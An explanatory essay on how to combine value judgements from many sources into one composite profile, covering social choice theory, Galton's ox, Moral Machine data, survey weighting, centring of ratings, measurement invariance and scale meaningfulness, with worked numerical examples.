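# Combining Value Judgements from Many Sources into One Profile

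## What is combined, and for what purpose

Combining value judgements means taking what several people, texts or institutions consider important, and how important they consider it, and producing a single statement that represents them all. Governments, survey researchers and AI developers all have reasons to do this. When a city lets residents vote on part of its budget, for instance, only a few of them do. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) reports that 137,622 people, about 6.5 per cent of residents, took part in the 2023 vote in Paris, and that such low turnout tends to tilt the results towards wealthier citizens. The paper proposes estimating what the whole population values, combining the estimates into one statement of the city's priorities, and using it alongside the votes to allocate the money.

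Much of the theory comes from the study of voting. In eighteenth-century France, Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet defended rival ways of turning many voters' rankings into one result. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton studied how to combine numerical estimates, using a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Borda, Condorcet and their successors compared the properties of particular procedures. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead started with requirements that any acceptable procedure should meet, and proved that no procedure for combining rankings meets all of a short and plausible list of them. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 under what conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem about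 yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions, and a further branch called judgment aggregation has developed since then. The whole field is called social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results with no single theory behind them.

### Sources, profiles and rules

A *source* is anything whose value judgements go into the combination, such as a person, a religious text, a country's answers to a survey, or a court. Abia Alonso and colleagues treat a *value* as a deeply held belief that guides decisions by marking out what is important and desirable. To make this exact enough for a computer, they represent each value as a pair of functions that score an action in a given context from −1 to 1, one for doing the action and one for avoiding it. In a traffic accident, for example, under benevolence, helping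 scores 1 and failing to help scores −1. Many applications need only a name for each value and some indication of how much it matters to the source. A source's *value profile* is a list of values with a weight, a rating or a rank for each.

An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes the profiles of all the sources and returns one profile, the *composite profile*. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) defines rules this way for judgements of any kind. Dietrich and List, like other social choice theorists, use "profile" for the full list of everybody's inputs, whereas a value profile belongs to one source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two recipes count as the same rule if they always yield the same output from the same inputs, and then counts the possible rules. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, the votes can fall in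 eight ways, each of which can lead to a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, but anyone who picks one needs a reason other than that it combines the answers, since every rule does that.

Suppose that three sources rate honesty, loyalty and fairness from 0 to 10:

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source A | 8 | 5 | 2 |
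| Source B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Source C | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The *mean*, or ordinary average, is the sum of a value's ratings divided by the number of sources. For honesty that is (8 + 2 + 5)/3 = 5. The *median* is the middle rating when the ratings are in order, and in this table it is also 5 for every value. The two usually differ, though. If Source A had rated honesty 10 instead of 8, the mean would have risen to about 5.7 and the median would have stayed at 5.

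A *weight* is a number that sets how much one item counts relative to others. Two kinds of weight are easy to confuse here. A source may give honesty more weight than loyalty, which is part of its value profile. The aggregation rule, however, includes the weight that whoever combines the profiles gives to each source. If Source A counts for half and the other two sources for a quarter each, the composite is (5.75, 5, 4.25), with honesty highest. With equal weights, it is (5, 5, 5).

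### Describing, deciding, estimating

A composite has to be judged by its purpose. It may be meant to *describe* what the members of a group in fact value, or to reach a *fair decision* on the group's behalf, giving each member due influence. It may also be meant to *estimate what is really valuable*, treating the sources as witnesses, each with a partial and fallible view. These aims call for different tests. If a group is mostly prejudiced, an accurate description of its values can be a bad basis for a decision, and even a fair vote can lead to a false conclusion.

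Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make the same distinction between fairness and truth for probabilities. A collective opinion may need to represent the individual opinions fairly, or it may need to reflect the evidence and track the truth. If some members of a climate panel know more than others, tracking the truth favours giving them more weight, while fairness might require equal weights for all. Dietrich and List argue that averaging the members' probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, even if the more competent members get larger weights. Their argument concerns the probabilities of factual events and would need further work to carry over to ratings of honesty or loyalty, but it is still a reason not to assume that a rule is accurate because it is fair.

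They also ask whether members are supposed to adopt the collective opinion as their own or only act on it when they represent the group. The same question arises for values, since a committee member can carry out a compromise while still thinking it mistaken.

Galton's ox is a case where fairness and truth diverge and where, unusually, a scale could settle the truth. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. For *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and put the other 787 in order. The median guess was 1,207 lb, 0.8 per cent above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. The story has become a stock example of the wisdom of crowds, and Galton himself took it as a credit to democratic judgement.

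But Galton chose the median as a rule for voting, not for its accuracy. A week earlier, as Karl Pearson recounts in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he had asked how a jury should fix damages, or a committee the size of a grant, when every member proposes a different sum and all should have equal authority. Unlike the weight of an ox, such a sum has no true value to measure. Galton proposed the median because a majority will think any other sum too high or too low. He complained that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness, a remark Pearson quotes in *Statistical Investigations*. When Hooker wrote to *Nature* that the mean of the guesses was probably closer to the ox's weight, Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that Hooker had not quite appreciated his main contention, which concerned the verdict that a ballot must give.

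Hooker's point was nonetheless better than he knew. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found slips in the published figures. The median guess was 1,208 lb, while the mean was 1,197 lb, exactly the weight of the ox. Wallis also reports that only one competitor chose the correct weight, and that it was the 353rd entry in the ordered list. This means 434 of the 787 guessed higher, so a majority would have voted that the ox weighed more than it did. The case shows that the verdict with the best democratic credentials can differ from the most accurate one, even when both come from the same guesses. One ox does not show that means are better estimates than medians.

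Value judgements can't be checked against a measurement, as guesses of weight can, and this makes it easier to shift from one purpose to another without noticing. One example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed the probability that players would spare a character, averaging over all the others. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an old one, which was among the strongest preferences in the data.

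The figure's standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it, is 0.0008, so it describes the people who played about as well as survey research can. It is a less reliable description of humanity, because the players selected themselves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out in defence that people in countries culturally closer to the United States also played more like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This is somewhat reassuring, but a correlation across countries cannot show whether the players in any one country resembled the rest of its population.

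The same figure has much weaker support as an estimate of what a car ought to do. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed a rule against any distinction by personal features such as age. The players' preference conflicts with that rule, and the fact that they made forty million decisions doesn't show which is right. The tiny standard error measures how well the figure captures what the players chose, not whether they chose well. The commission's rule doesn't prove that they chose badly, either. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this, but should expect to have to explain themselves and to face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* raised the possibility that most respondents might well agree with the experts if given time to reflect. In that case,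 the composite would misrepresent its own sources' considered views. That is conjecture, but Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told the magazine that they did not know how preferences in an online game translate into actual behaviour.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses Moral Machine data to decide new dilemmas rather than only describe people's judgements. Its method learns a separate model of each of 1,303,778 voters' preferences from 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outcomes is better. It then combines the voters' preferences to reach a decision. One way to combine such models is to average their numerical parameters. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and Heidari (2023) studied how fair this is when a population consists of a majority and a minority, and the members of each group share the same preferences.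 Even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more.

A small calculation helps explain the result. Suppose each group's priorities are represented by an arrow, both arrows are equally long, and the possible dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions in a plane. Suppose also that the minority is 30 per cent of the population. If its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average arrow lies about 23 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's arrow points mostly against the majority's, so the average lies only about 19 degrees from the majority's and the minority wins about 12.5 per cent. Someone who thinks influence should be proportional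 to numbers will call this unfair, but a strict majoritarian will not, because on that view the minority has no claim to win any dispute. So "a fair decision" is too vague a purpose until someone has said which kind of fairness they want.

### From raw judgements to a composite

People make many of the decisions that shape the result before there are any ratings to combine. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the process *value inference* and divide it into three steps. *Identification* determines which values are relevant to the context. For traffic planning, security is relevant and tradition probably is not. *Estimation* works out each source's value profile from questionnaires, from choices or from the reasons people give for their choices. *Aggregation* combines the profiles. In the example of honesty, loyalty and fairness, only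 aggregation remained, because the three values had already been chosen and the nine ratings collected.

A person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse that order during a pandemic, so a profile estimated correctly in one setting can be wrong in another.

A mistake at one step can easily look like a mistake at another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose estimated profile differs noticeably from the composite. The list of values may leave out something she cares about, or the software may have misread her votes and comments. She may also dispute the comparison itself, in which case the investigators would need to re-examine how they combined the profiles. Or there may be no mistake, and Amber disagrees with most of her fellow citizens. The composite doesn't show which explanation is true, and in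 the last case "correcting" her profile would erase a real disagreement.

Aggregation has received less attention than identification or estimation, at least for values. In 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of only one published method designed to aggregate whole systems of values, compared with several for the other two tasks. They argue that voting theory, despite its long history, cannot fill the gap directly, because it normally treats the options as indivisible items that mean the same to everybody. Two sources may both rank security first even when one has gun control in mind and the other the freedom to carry a gun in self-defence.

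## Choosing the sources and putting their judgements in one form

### Who counts, and for how much

Anyone building a composite must decide whose judgements to include before deciding how to combine them. Baum (2020), writing about AI systems designed to follow society's aggregate views, calls this a choice about *standing* and distinguishes it from *measurement*, the choice of how to find out what the included views are. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view for a designer to find, so the designer has to make these choices. Some choices may still be better than others, but anyone who publishes a composite should tell readers whose judgements it includes.

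Polls about AI show how much it can matter whose views are counted. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports a comparison that Emma Pierson presented at a workshop in Berkeley. AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude are generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans is generally negative. Someone who wants to know what "people" think would get opposite answers from the two groups, however carefully they averaged the responses. Dai also worries about paid study participants. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and those at the workshop were unsure how this affects who signs up.

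When it is impractical to ask everybody, some people have to represent the rest. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses how AI developers might choose the people whose judgements they use to train language models. Developers could take a representative sample, or they could let the people affected elect representatives or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may delegate it in turn. A sample describes a population better, but elected representatives have a mandate to decide for it. Small children and animals can do neither, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others may have to represent them. So far, developers have chosen people less carefully, mostly recruiting them through online labour marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk.

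Even with a good sample, the responses have to be weighted. The European Social Survey asks people across Europe about their attitudes and values every two years. For the 2012 round, GESIS, a German social science institute, lists 752 respondents in Iceland and 2,958 in Germany. Counting each respondent equally gives Germany nearly four times Iceland's influence. Counting each country equally gives the two the same influence, and counting each inhabitant equally gives Germany about 250 times Iceland's. Counting inhabitants is the natural choice for a composite that describes Europeans. Counting countries makes sense if the countries themselves are the sources, for instance when their governments have to agree on a joint declaration. Counting respondents is hard to justify, because the size of a national sample depends on the survey's design and not on the country's population.

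Weights can also correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that low-income residents make up 40 per cent of a city but only 20 per cent of those who vote on its budget. Counting each of their votes as two, and every other vote as three-quarters, restores the proportions. The weighted result represents low-income residents' views only if those who voted resemble those who did not. With texts, the problem is often that some sources are counted several times. If six of ten professional codes copy most of their wording from one original, equal weights in effect count that original six times.

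Weighting sources by expertise fits the aim of estimating what is really valuable, but it is hard to tell who the experts are when there is no measurement to check value judgements against. A traffic engineer may know how many lives a new junction would save but be no better than other residents at weighing those lives against longer journeys. It would be reasonable to give the engineer extra weight on the number of lives and equal weight on the trade-off, as long as the inputs record the two separately.

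### When one word has several meanings

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, do keep them apart. For each source they record how much each value matters and, separately, how well each option does by that value. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and care about power, tradition and safety. Each friend's three weights add up to 1. These are the entries for safety, with the means added:

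| | Weight of safety | Safety of private car (1–7) | Safety of car sharing (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 1 |
| Friend 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Friend 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Friend 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 7 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 3.5 | 4 |

The mean weights for power and tradition are 0.35 and 0.275, so safety is the group's first priority. But putting safety first would lead Friend 1 to drive and Friend 4 to share. Averaging the safety ratings as well makes the two options nearly equal, which is roughly Friend 3's view but contradicts Friends 1 and 4. Friend 2 prefers car sharing on safety because he considers himself a bad driver, so some of the disagreement isn't about what safety means.

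Abia Alonso and colleagues call a judgement *universal* when all sources apply a value in the same way, and *personal* when each source has its own interpretation. In traffic planning, nearly everyone connects security with the probability of an accident, so it is fairly safe to assume a shared meaning and combine only the priorities. This assumption saves much work but may hide moral differences. Personal judgements preserve those differences, but the sources' priorities can then no longer be compared directly. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend combining personal interpretations when they differ slightly. When interpretations are opposed, as with security in the American gun debate, combining them may produce one that nobody holds, and they suggest three remedies for this.

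One option is to split the value. If "security" becomes "public security" and "personal security", supporters of gun regulation can put public security first and supporters of gun ownership can put personal security first. This turns a disagreement about meaning into one about priorities, which an aggregation rule can handle. It works only if the new names match what divides people. Many opponents of gun control believe that armed citizens make the public safer, so they could put public security first too. The composite would then show agreement even though the two sides dispute what guns do.

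The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory of values contains a similar split. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines societal security as safety and stability in the wider society, and personal security as safety in one's immediate environment. The newest version of the European Social Survey's values questionnaire has an item for each. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this version with 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine and elsewhere. Even a narrower value can be read in more than one way. The societal item, for example, concerns a strong state that can defend its citizens, and one comment was that it was unclear which state this meant. The researchers added a note for translators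 explaining that it means the country where the respondent lives.

The second remedy is to group the sources by interpretation and produce a composite for each group. This preserves what people mean but no longer gives a single result. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows for several groups, but it assumes that everyone shares one meaning for each value and that the groups differ only in their priorities. This assumption would suit judgements about traffic better than judgements about guns.

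The sources can also discuss the issue first. Abia Alonso and colleagues point to evidence that even incomplete deliberation can produce a *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on the concepts at issue while still disagreeing about what to do. The results depend on who takes part, though, and groups are prone to conformity and polarisation. The Delphi method reduces the social pressure by having experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds. Deliberation doesn't help with old texts, because their authors can't be asked what they meant.

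Living sources can give examples of what they mean by a value. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, researchers asked people in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which each of 23 values was relevant, including who was involved and what they did. They expected the answers to differ with local experience. For instance, people might connect corruption with equality more readily where corruption is widespread. Asking each source for one example of each value is an easy way to find out, before combining their judgements, whether they use the same word for different concerns.

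### Turning text into scores

Laws, scriptures, speeches and open-ended survey answers don't come with ratings. Someone has to *code* them, which means marking which values a passage expresses and then scoring how much each one matters. Coders usually work from a codebook that defines each value and gives examples.

The codebook's list of values can remove differences between sources before any averaging across them. In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), Schwartz groups specific values into ten broad ones and puts both "honest" and "loyal" under benevolence. In the first section's example, Source A rated honesty 8 and loyalty 5, while Source B rated them 2 and 8. Averaging each source's two ratings under benevolence gives 6.5 for A and 5 for B, which no longer shows that they rank honesty and loyalty in opposite orders.

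Scoring the importance of each value is harder still. Counting mentions is easy, but it measures how much a text discusses a value rather than how important that value is to the author. A company's code of conduct may spend four pages on gifts from suppliers and one line on human life, but this doesn't show that the company cares more about gifts. Passages in which an author gives up some of one value for another are better evidence of importance, though many texts contain few of them.

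Conitzer and colleagues note that free-form comments are natural to give and informative, but hard to use directly in training. They suggest that a language model could turn these comments into formal data such as a partial ranking. Coding by a language model needs the same check as coding by people, with at least two coders working independently on the same passages and comparing the results.

The raw percentage of agreement overstates how well coders agree, because some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is a common correction. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages expresses loyalty. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to ten of them. They agree on 80 per cent. But each said yes 30 per cent of the time, and two coders answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent.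 Kappa divides the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa this low is a reason to revise the definition of loyalty and have the coders try again on new passages.

Coders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two coders from the same background can misread a foreign text in the same way, and two runs of one language model are even more likely to.

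Some judgements will be missing. GESIS treats refusals and "don't know" answers to the European values questionnaire as missing because they express neither approval nor disapproval. Its averages for the individual questions use answers from 50,560 of the 54,673 respondents, presumably because the rest left something unanswered. Gaps in texts are larger and harder to interpret. An author might leave out honesty because they think it unimportant, because everyone takes it for granted, or because the text is about something else.

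The way missing ratings are treated can change the ranking. In the first section's table, honesty, loyalty and fairness all had a mean of 5. If Source C had not rated loyalty, the mean of the other two ratings would be 6.5, putting loyalty first. Counting the missing rating as zero would give a mean of about 4.3 and put loyalty last. Zero is justified only if there is reason to think the source would have called loyalty worthless. Otherwise it is better to leave the entry blank, state how many sources each figure is based on, and check whether plausible values for the missing ratings would change the order.

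### Sources that rate everything high

Some people rate nearly every value as highly important, some stay near the middle of the scale, and others give high ratings to only a few. These habits are called *response styles*, and Schwartz considers correcting for them critical when comparing individuals or groups. In his view, attitudes and behaviour depend on trade-offs between values, so what matters is how important a value is relative to the person's other values.

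The European questionnaire consists of 21 short portraits, such as a person to whom it is important to be rich. Respondents say how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale, and two or three portraits together measure each of Schwartz's ten values. GESIS recommends *centring* the scores for comparisons between people: take the mean of a respondent's 21 answers and subtract it from each of that respondent's value scores. The same procedure works on simpler ratings:

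| | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness | Own mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source D | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Source E | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Before centring, D's lowest rating is above E's highest. After it, both profiles are (+1, 0, −1).

If the composite is a mean and no ratings are missing, centring does not change the order of the values or the gaps between them. Centring subtracts one number from all of a source's ratings, so it lowers every value's mean by the same amount. In the European figures, for example, GESIS reports mean scores across all countries of 4.96 for benevolence, 4.82 for universalism, 4.37 for tradition and 4.19 for conformity. The centred means are 0.64, 0.51, 0.06 and −0.12, each about 4.31 lower.

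Centring makes a difference when one compares sources, sorts them into groups, takes medians or has missing ratings. Suppose D had not rated fairness. The uncentred means would be 6.5, 5.5 and 2, and fairness would look far less important than loyalty only because the generous rater had skipped it. Centring reduces the gap between loyalty and fairness from 3.5 to 0.75. With D's rating included, the gap would be 1.

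Centring discards the overall level of the ratings. D may care deeply about all three values and E about none, or they may just use the scale differently, and the centred profiles don't show which is true. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this level is often meaningful. They suggest that people with high mean ratings are more guided by values in general, and should therefore feel better about their lives. In the 2012 European data, a person's mean rating correlated 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only 0.11 with being religious. Centring also cut the correlation between self-direction (the value of independent thought and action) and a sense of direction in life from 0.23 to 0.11.

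A tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain why people who say they resemble the portraits also say they feel positive about themselves. Mean ratings also had a correlation of 0.14 with self-rated health, which respondents rated from very bad to very good rather than by agreeing with a statement. A general tendency to give favourable answers might still explain both correlations.

Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, used simulated data to test when centring helps. Centred scores were more accurate when a common factor, such as a response style, affected all the ratings, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that both centring and not centring can cause bias, and gives no general advice. It is hard to tell from real data which situation applies. Borg and Bardi found that 98 per cent of the correlations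 between the ten values in the European data were positive, which could reflect either real correlations between the values or a shared habit of rating everything high.

Centring also leaves differences in spread. A source with ratings of 10, 5 and 0 has a centred profile of (+5, 0, −5) and shifts the mean five times as much as D. Dividing each profile by its spread would remove this difference, but Schwartz warns that it multiplies the effect of errors in individual answers. The correction he describes as most common leaves the spread unchanged, on the assumption that some people really distinguish more sharply between their values than others.

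### Whether a questionnaire works alike in every group

Survey researchers try to make a questionnaire mean the same in every language. For most of Schwartz's questionnaires, one person translates the English and another, who has not seen the original, translates the result back. Schwartz then comments on the differences, and the cycle typically runs three times. This catches wording errors, but it can't establish that people with the same values will give the same answers.

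*Measurement invariance* is the statistical test for that. The test treats each answer as the sum of a starting level, a multiple of the person's underlying value, and random error:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The *loading* is how strongly the answer changes with the value, and the *intercept* is the expected answer from someone at zero on the underlying scale. Researchers fit this model to all groups at once and add constraints in stages. *Configural* invariance requires only that the same questions belong to the same values in every group. *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, and *scalar* invariance requires equal intercepts as well. If a stage makes the model fit much worse, the groups differ in what that stage required to be equal.

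GESIS ran the test on the 2012 answers from 29 countries. It mainly measured fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect, and counted a drop of more than 0.01 as failure. The index was 0.892 at the configural stage and 0.887 with equal loadings, so equal loadings passed. With equal intercepts, the index dropped to 0.804. GESIS concludes that researchers can compare mean scores within a country but not between countries.

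To see why intercepts matter, suppose the word for "humble" in one country's translation sounds more like "meek". People there might rate themselves half a point lower on the tradition questions than equally traditional people elsewhere, which would lower the country's mean without reflecting a difference in values. Centring would remove little of this false gap. If a person's answers to both tradition questions are half a point too low, their mean over all 21 answers falls by less than 0.05, so about 0.45 of the gap remains. Centring corrects for a habit that affects all answers equally, not for a problem with particular questions. GESIS's advice to compare countries on centred scores therefore fits poorly with its own test.

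Passing the test would not be enough for a composite, either, because a value profile compares values with one another and some portraits may be easier to identify with than others. Being loyal to one's friends has a mean of 5.09 across the 29 countries, while being rich and having expensive things has 3.10. Some of that difference could come from the wording, even if the wording works the same way in every country. Schwartz's evidence suggests that this isn't a large problem for the overall order. An older questionnaire asks directly how important abstract values are instead of using portraits. The average importance of the ten values on the two instruments correlated at 0.95 among Israeli students, 0.99 among German students and 0.83 in two separate Italian samples.

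In its 2025–26 round, the European Social Survey replaced the 21 portraits with 20 shorter, single-sentence ones. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but they postponed the invariance tests until the data were available. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so pooling rounds from before and after the change combines two different instruments.

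## When ratings may be averaged

Averaging importance ratings assumes that the steps of the scale are equal in size, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much importance as going from 4 to 5, and that a step represents the same amount of importance for every source. An average can still be calculated when either assumption is false.

### Scales and relabelling

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers mean. Three of his types matter here. On an *ordinal* scale, such as one running from "not important" (1) to "extremely important" (5), only the order of the numbers is meaningful. A 4 is higher than a 3, but the step between them may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal gaps in the thing measured, but zero is set by convention. On a *ratio*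 scale, such as weight in kilograms, zero means none, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as heavy as another.

Each type of scale allows certain relabellings, which change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows multiplying every number by the same positive amount and adding a constant, and a ratio scale allows only the multiplication. A conclusion is *meaningful* if it still holds after every allowed relabelling, since otherwise it depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

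Dietrich and List use temperature as an example of a scale on which averages are meaningful. Estimates of 10 °C and 20 °C have a mean of 15 °C, which is 59 °F. Converting the estimates to 50 °F and 68 °F before averaging also gives 59 °F. They contrast this with the severity of earthquakes, which one could measure on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose each step on the logarithmic scale represents ten times as much ground movement. Two experts rate one earthquake at 5 and 7 on this scale, and both rate another at 6.2. The second has the higher mean, 6.2 against 6. But on a linear scale of ground movement, the first has a mean of 5.05 million units and the second only about 1.6 million. If the choice of scale is arbitrary, the means can't be used to tell which earthquake the experts consider more severe.

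The same thing can happen with values. Here two sources rate honesty and loyalty from 1 to 5, and the last two columns replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5:

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Honesty, relabelled | Loyalty, relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source F | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Source G | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Honesty ranks first with the original labels and loyalty with the new ones, although neither source's judgements have changed. The new labels would be reasonable for people who see a large difference between "not important" and "slightly important" but little between the top two grades.

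Sorting each value's ratings from lowest to highest and comparing them place by place shows whether relabelling could reverse the order of two means. If one value is never lower and is higher at least once, it has the higher mean under every relabelling that keeps the ratings in order. Honesty has both the lowest and the highest rating in the table, so it fails this test, and some such relabelling will reverse the result.

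Researchers routinely average ordinal answers, and they can reasonably defend this if the steps between ratings are close enough to equal that the result doesn't change. With the lowest and highest ratings fixed at 1 and 5, honesty still ranks above loyalty as long as the numbers assigned to the second and third ratings add up to less than 6. Equal steps give 2 + 3 = 5, so the steps would have to be fairly unequal to put loyalty first. Anyone who averages ordinal ratings can check whether their result holds by trying several plausible sets of numbers.

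The summaries that survive depend on the scale:

| Scale | Permissible relabelling | Summaries one can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Most common rating, median, other quantiles |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above 0 | Also the mean |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* above 0 | Also the geometric mean, and statements such as "twice as important" |

A *quantile*, such as the median, is the rating a given fraction of the way up the ordered list. An even number of sources gives two middle ratings, and taking the point halfway between them would mean averaging again. Dietrich and List suggest choosing the lower one, for example, or accepting anything between the two. In the table, the lower one puts loyalty ahead, 2 to 1, while the upper one would put honesty ahead, 5 to 3.

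The *geometric mean* of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. It is most useful when sources state ratios, as in the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which people say how many times as important one item is as another. Suppose one source considers honesty nine times as important as loyalty, and another considers loyalty nine times as important as honesty. The ratios of honesty to loyalty are 9 and 1/9, and their ordinary mean is about 4.6, which favours honesty. The ratios of loyalty to honesty are 1/9 and 9, so their mean is also about 4.6, which favours loyalty. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so it favours neither. Thomas Saaty, who devised the analytic hierarchy process, and János Aczél proved in 1983 that, under some technical conditions, only the geometric mean avoids this contradiction and also matches the sources' ratio whenever they all agree.

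The geometric mean also works when sources use different units. Suppose one source gives honesty a weight of 2 and loyalty 1, and another gives honesty 3 and loyalty 5. The ordinary mean puts loyalty first, 3 to 2.5. If the first source had expressed the same view as 20 and 10, honesty would lead 11.5 to 7.5. The geometric means are about 2.4 for honesty and 2.2 for loyalty. Multiplying one source's weights by ten raises both by the same factor, so honesty stays ahead. Aczél and the mathematician Fred Roberts later worked out which rules are possible for other combinations of scales.

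This tolerance requires a true zero. A single weight of 0 makes a value's geometric mean 0, however highly the other sources rate it. That might be acceptable if the source meant "no importance", but on many questionnaires 0 is only the lowest option.

### Comparing one source with another

The table for F and G applied the same relabelling to both sources' ratings, which assumes that a 3 from one means the same as a 3 from the other. If each source could have its own relabelling, even the median would be meaningless, because the ratings would have no common order in which to find the middle. The mean instead requires that a one-point difference mean the same from every source. In the discussion of centring, a source with ratings of 10, 5 and 0 moved the mean five times as much as one with ratings of 9, 8 and 7. That is appropriate if the first source cares five times as much about the differences,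 but it distorts the result if that source merely uses more of the scale.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen worked out what follows from assuming different degrees of comparability. His framework concerns people's welfare under different social arrangements, but it also applies to ratings of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A *level* comparison puts one source's rating above another's, as in "F cares more about honesty than G does about loyalty". A *unit* comparison compares the gaps between ratings, as in "the difference between honesty and loyalty matters twice as much to F as to G". A *zero* comparison concerns whether a rating is positive or negative, which makes sense if sources can oppose a value as well as support it.

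For each degree of comparability, Sen specified which changes to the numbers leave the information intact. A rule that respects that degree must return the same ranking before and after such a change:

| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | Comparable between sources | A rule it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal, no comparability | A separate order-preserving relabelling for each source | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
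| Interval, no comparability | *aᵢx* + *bᵢ*, with both numbers free to differ by source | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | One order-preserving relabelling for all | Levels | Ranking by the lowest rating |
| Interval, comparable units | *ax* + *bᵢ* | Gaps | Sum or mean |
| Interval, full comparability | *ax* + *b* | Levels and gaps | Either of the last two |
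| Ratio, full comparability | *ax* | Levels, gaps and zero | Sum of square roots |

Arrow's conditions, applied to values, require a rule to accept any ratings and return a complete and consistent ranking. The rule must put one value above another if every source does, rank any two values by their own ratings alone, and not simply follow one source. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when each source is measured finely enough that the gaps between its own ratings are meaningful, as long as ratings cannot be compared between sources (second row of the table).

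Ranking by the lowest rating, known as *maximin*, is a version of a principle that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for distributing goods in society. Maximin needs comparable levels, while the mean needs only comparable units, so centring doesn't change the order of the means. Adding the square roots of the ratings gives changes at the bottom of the scale more influence than equal changes at the top, so the position of zero matters.

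The European Social Survey's data passed the test for equal loadings but failed the test for equal intercepts. This doesn't show that countries have comparable units, because equal loadings would still pass if everyone in one country spread their answers twice as widely as people with the same values elsewhere. The statistical model would attribute the wider spread to larger differences between the people in that country.

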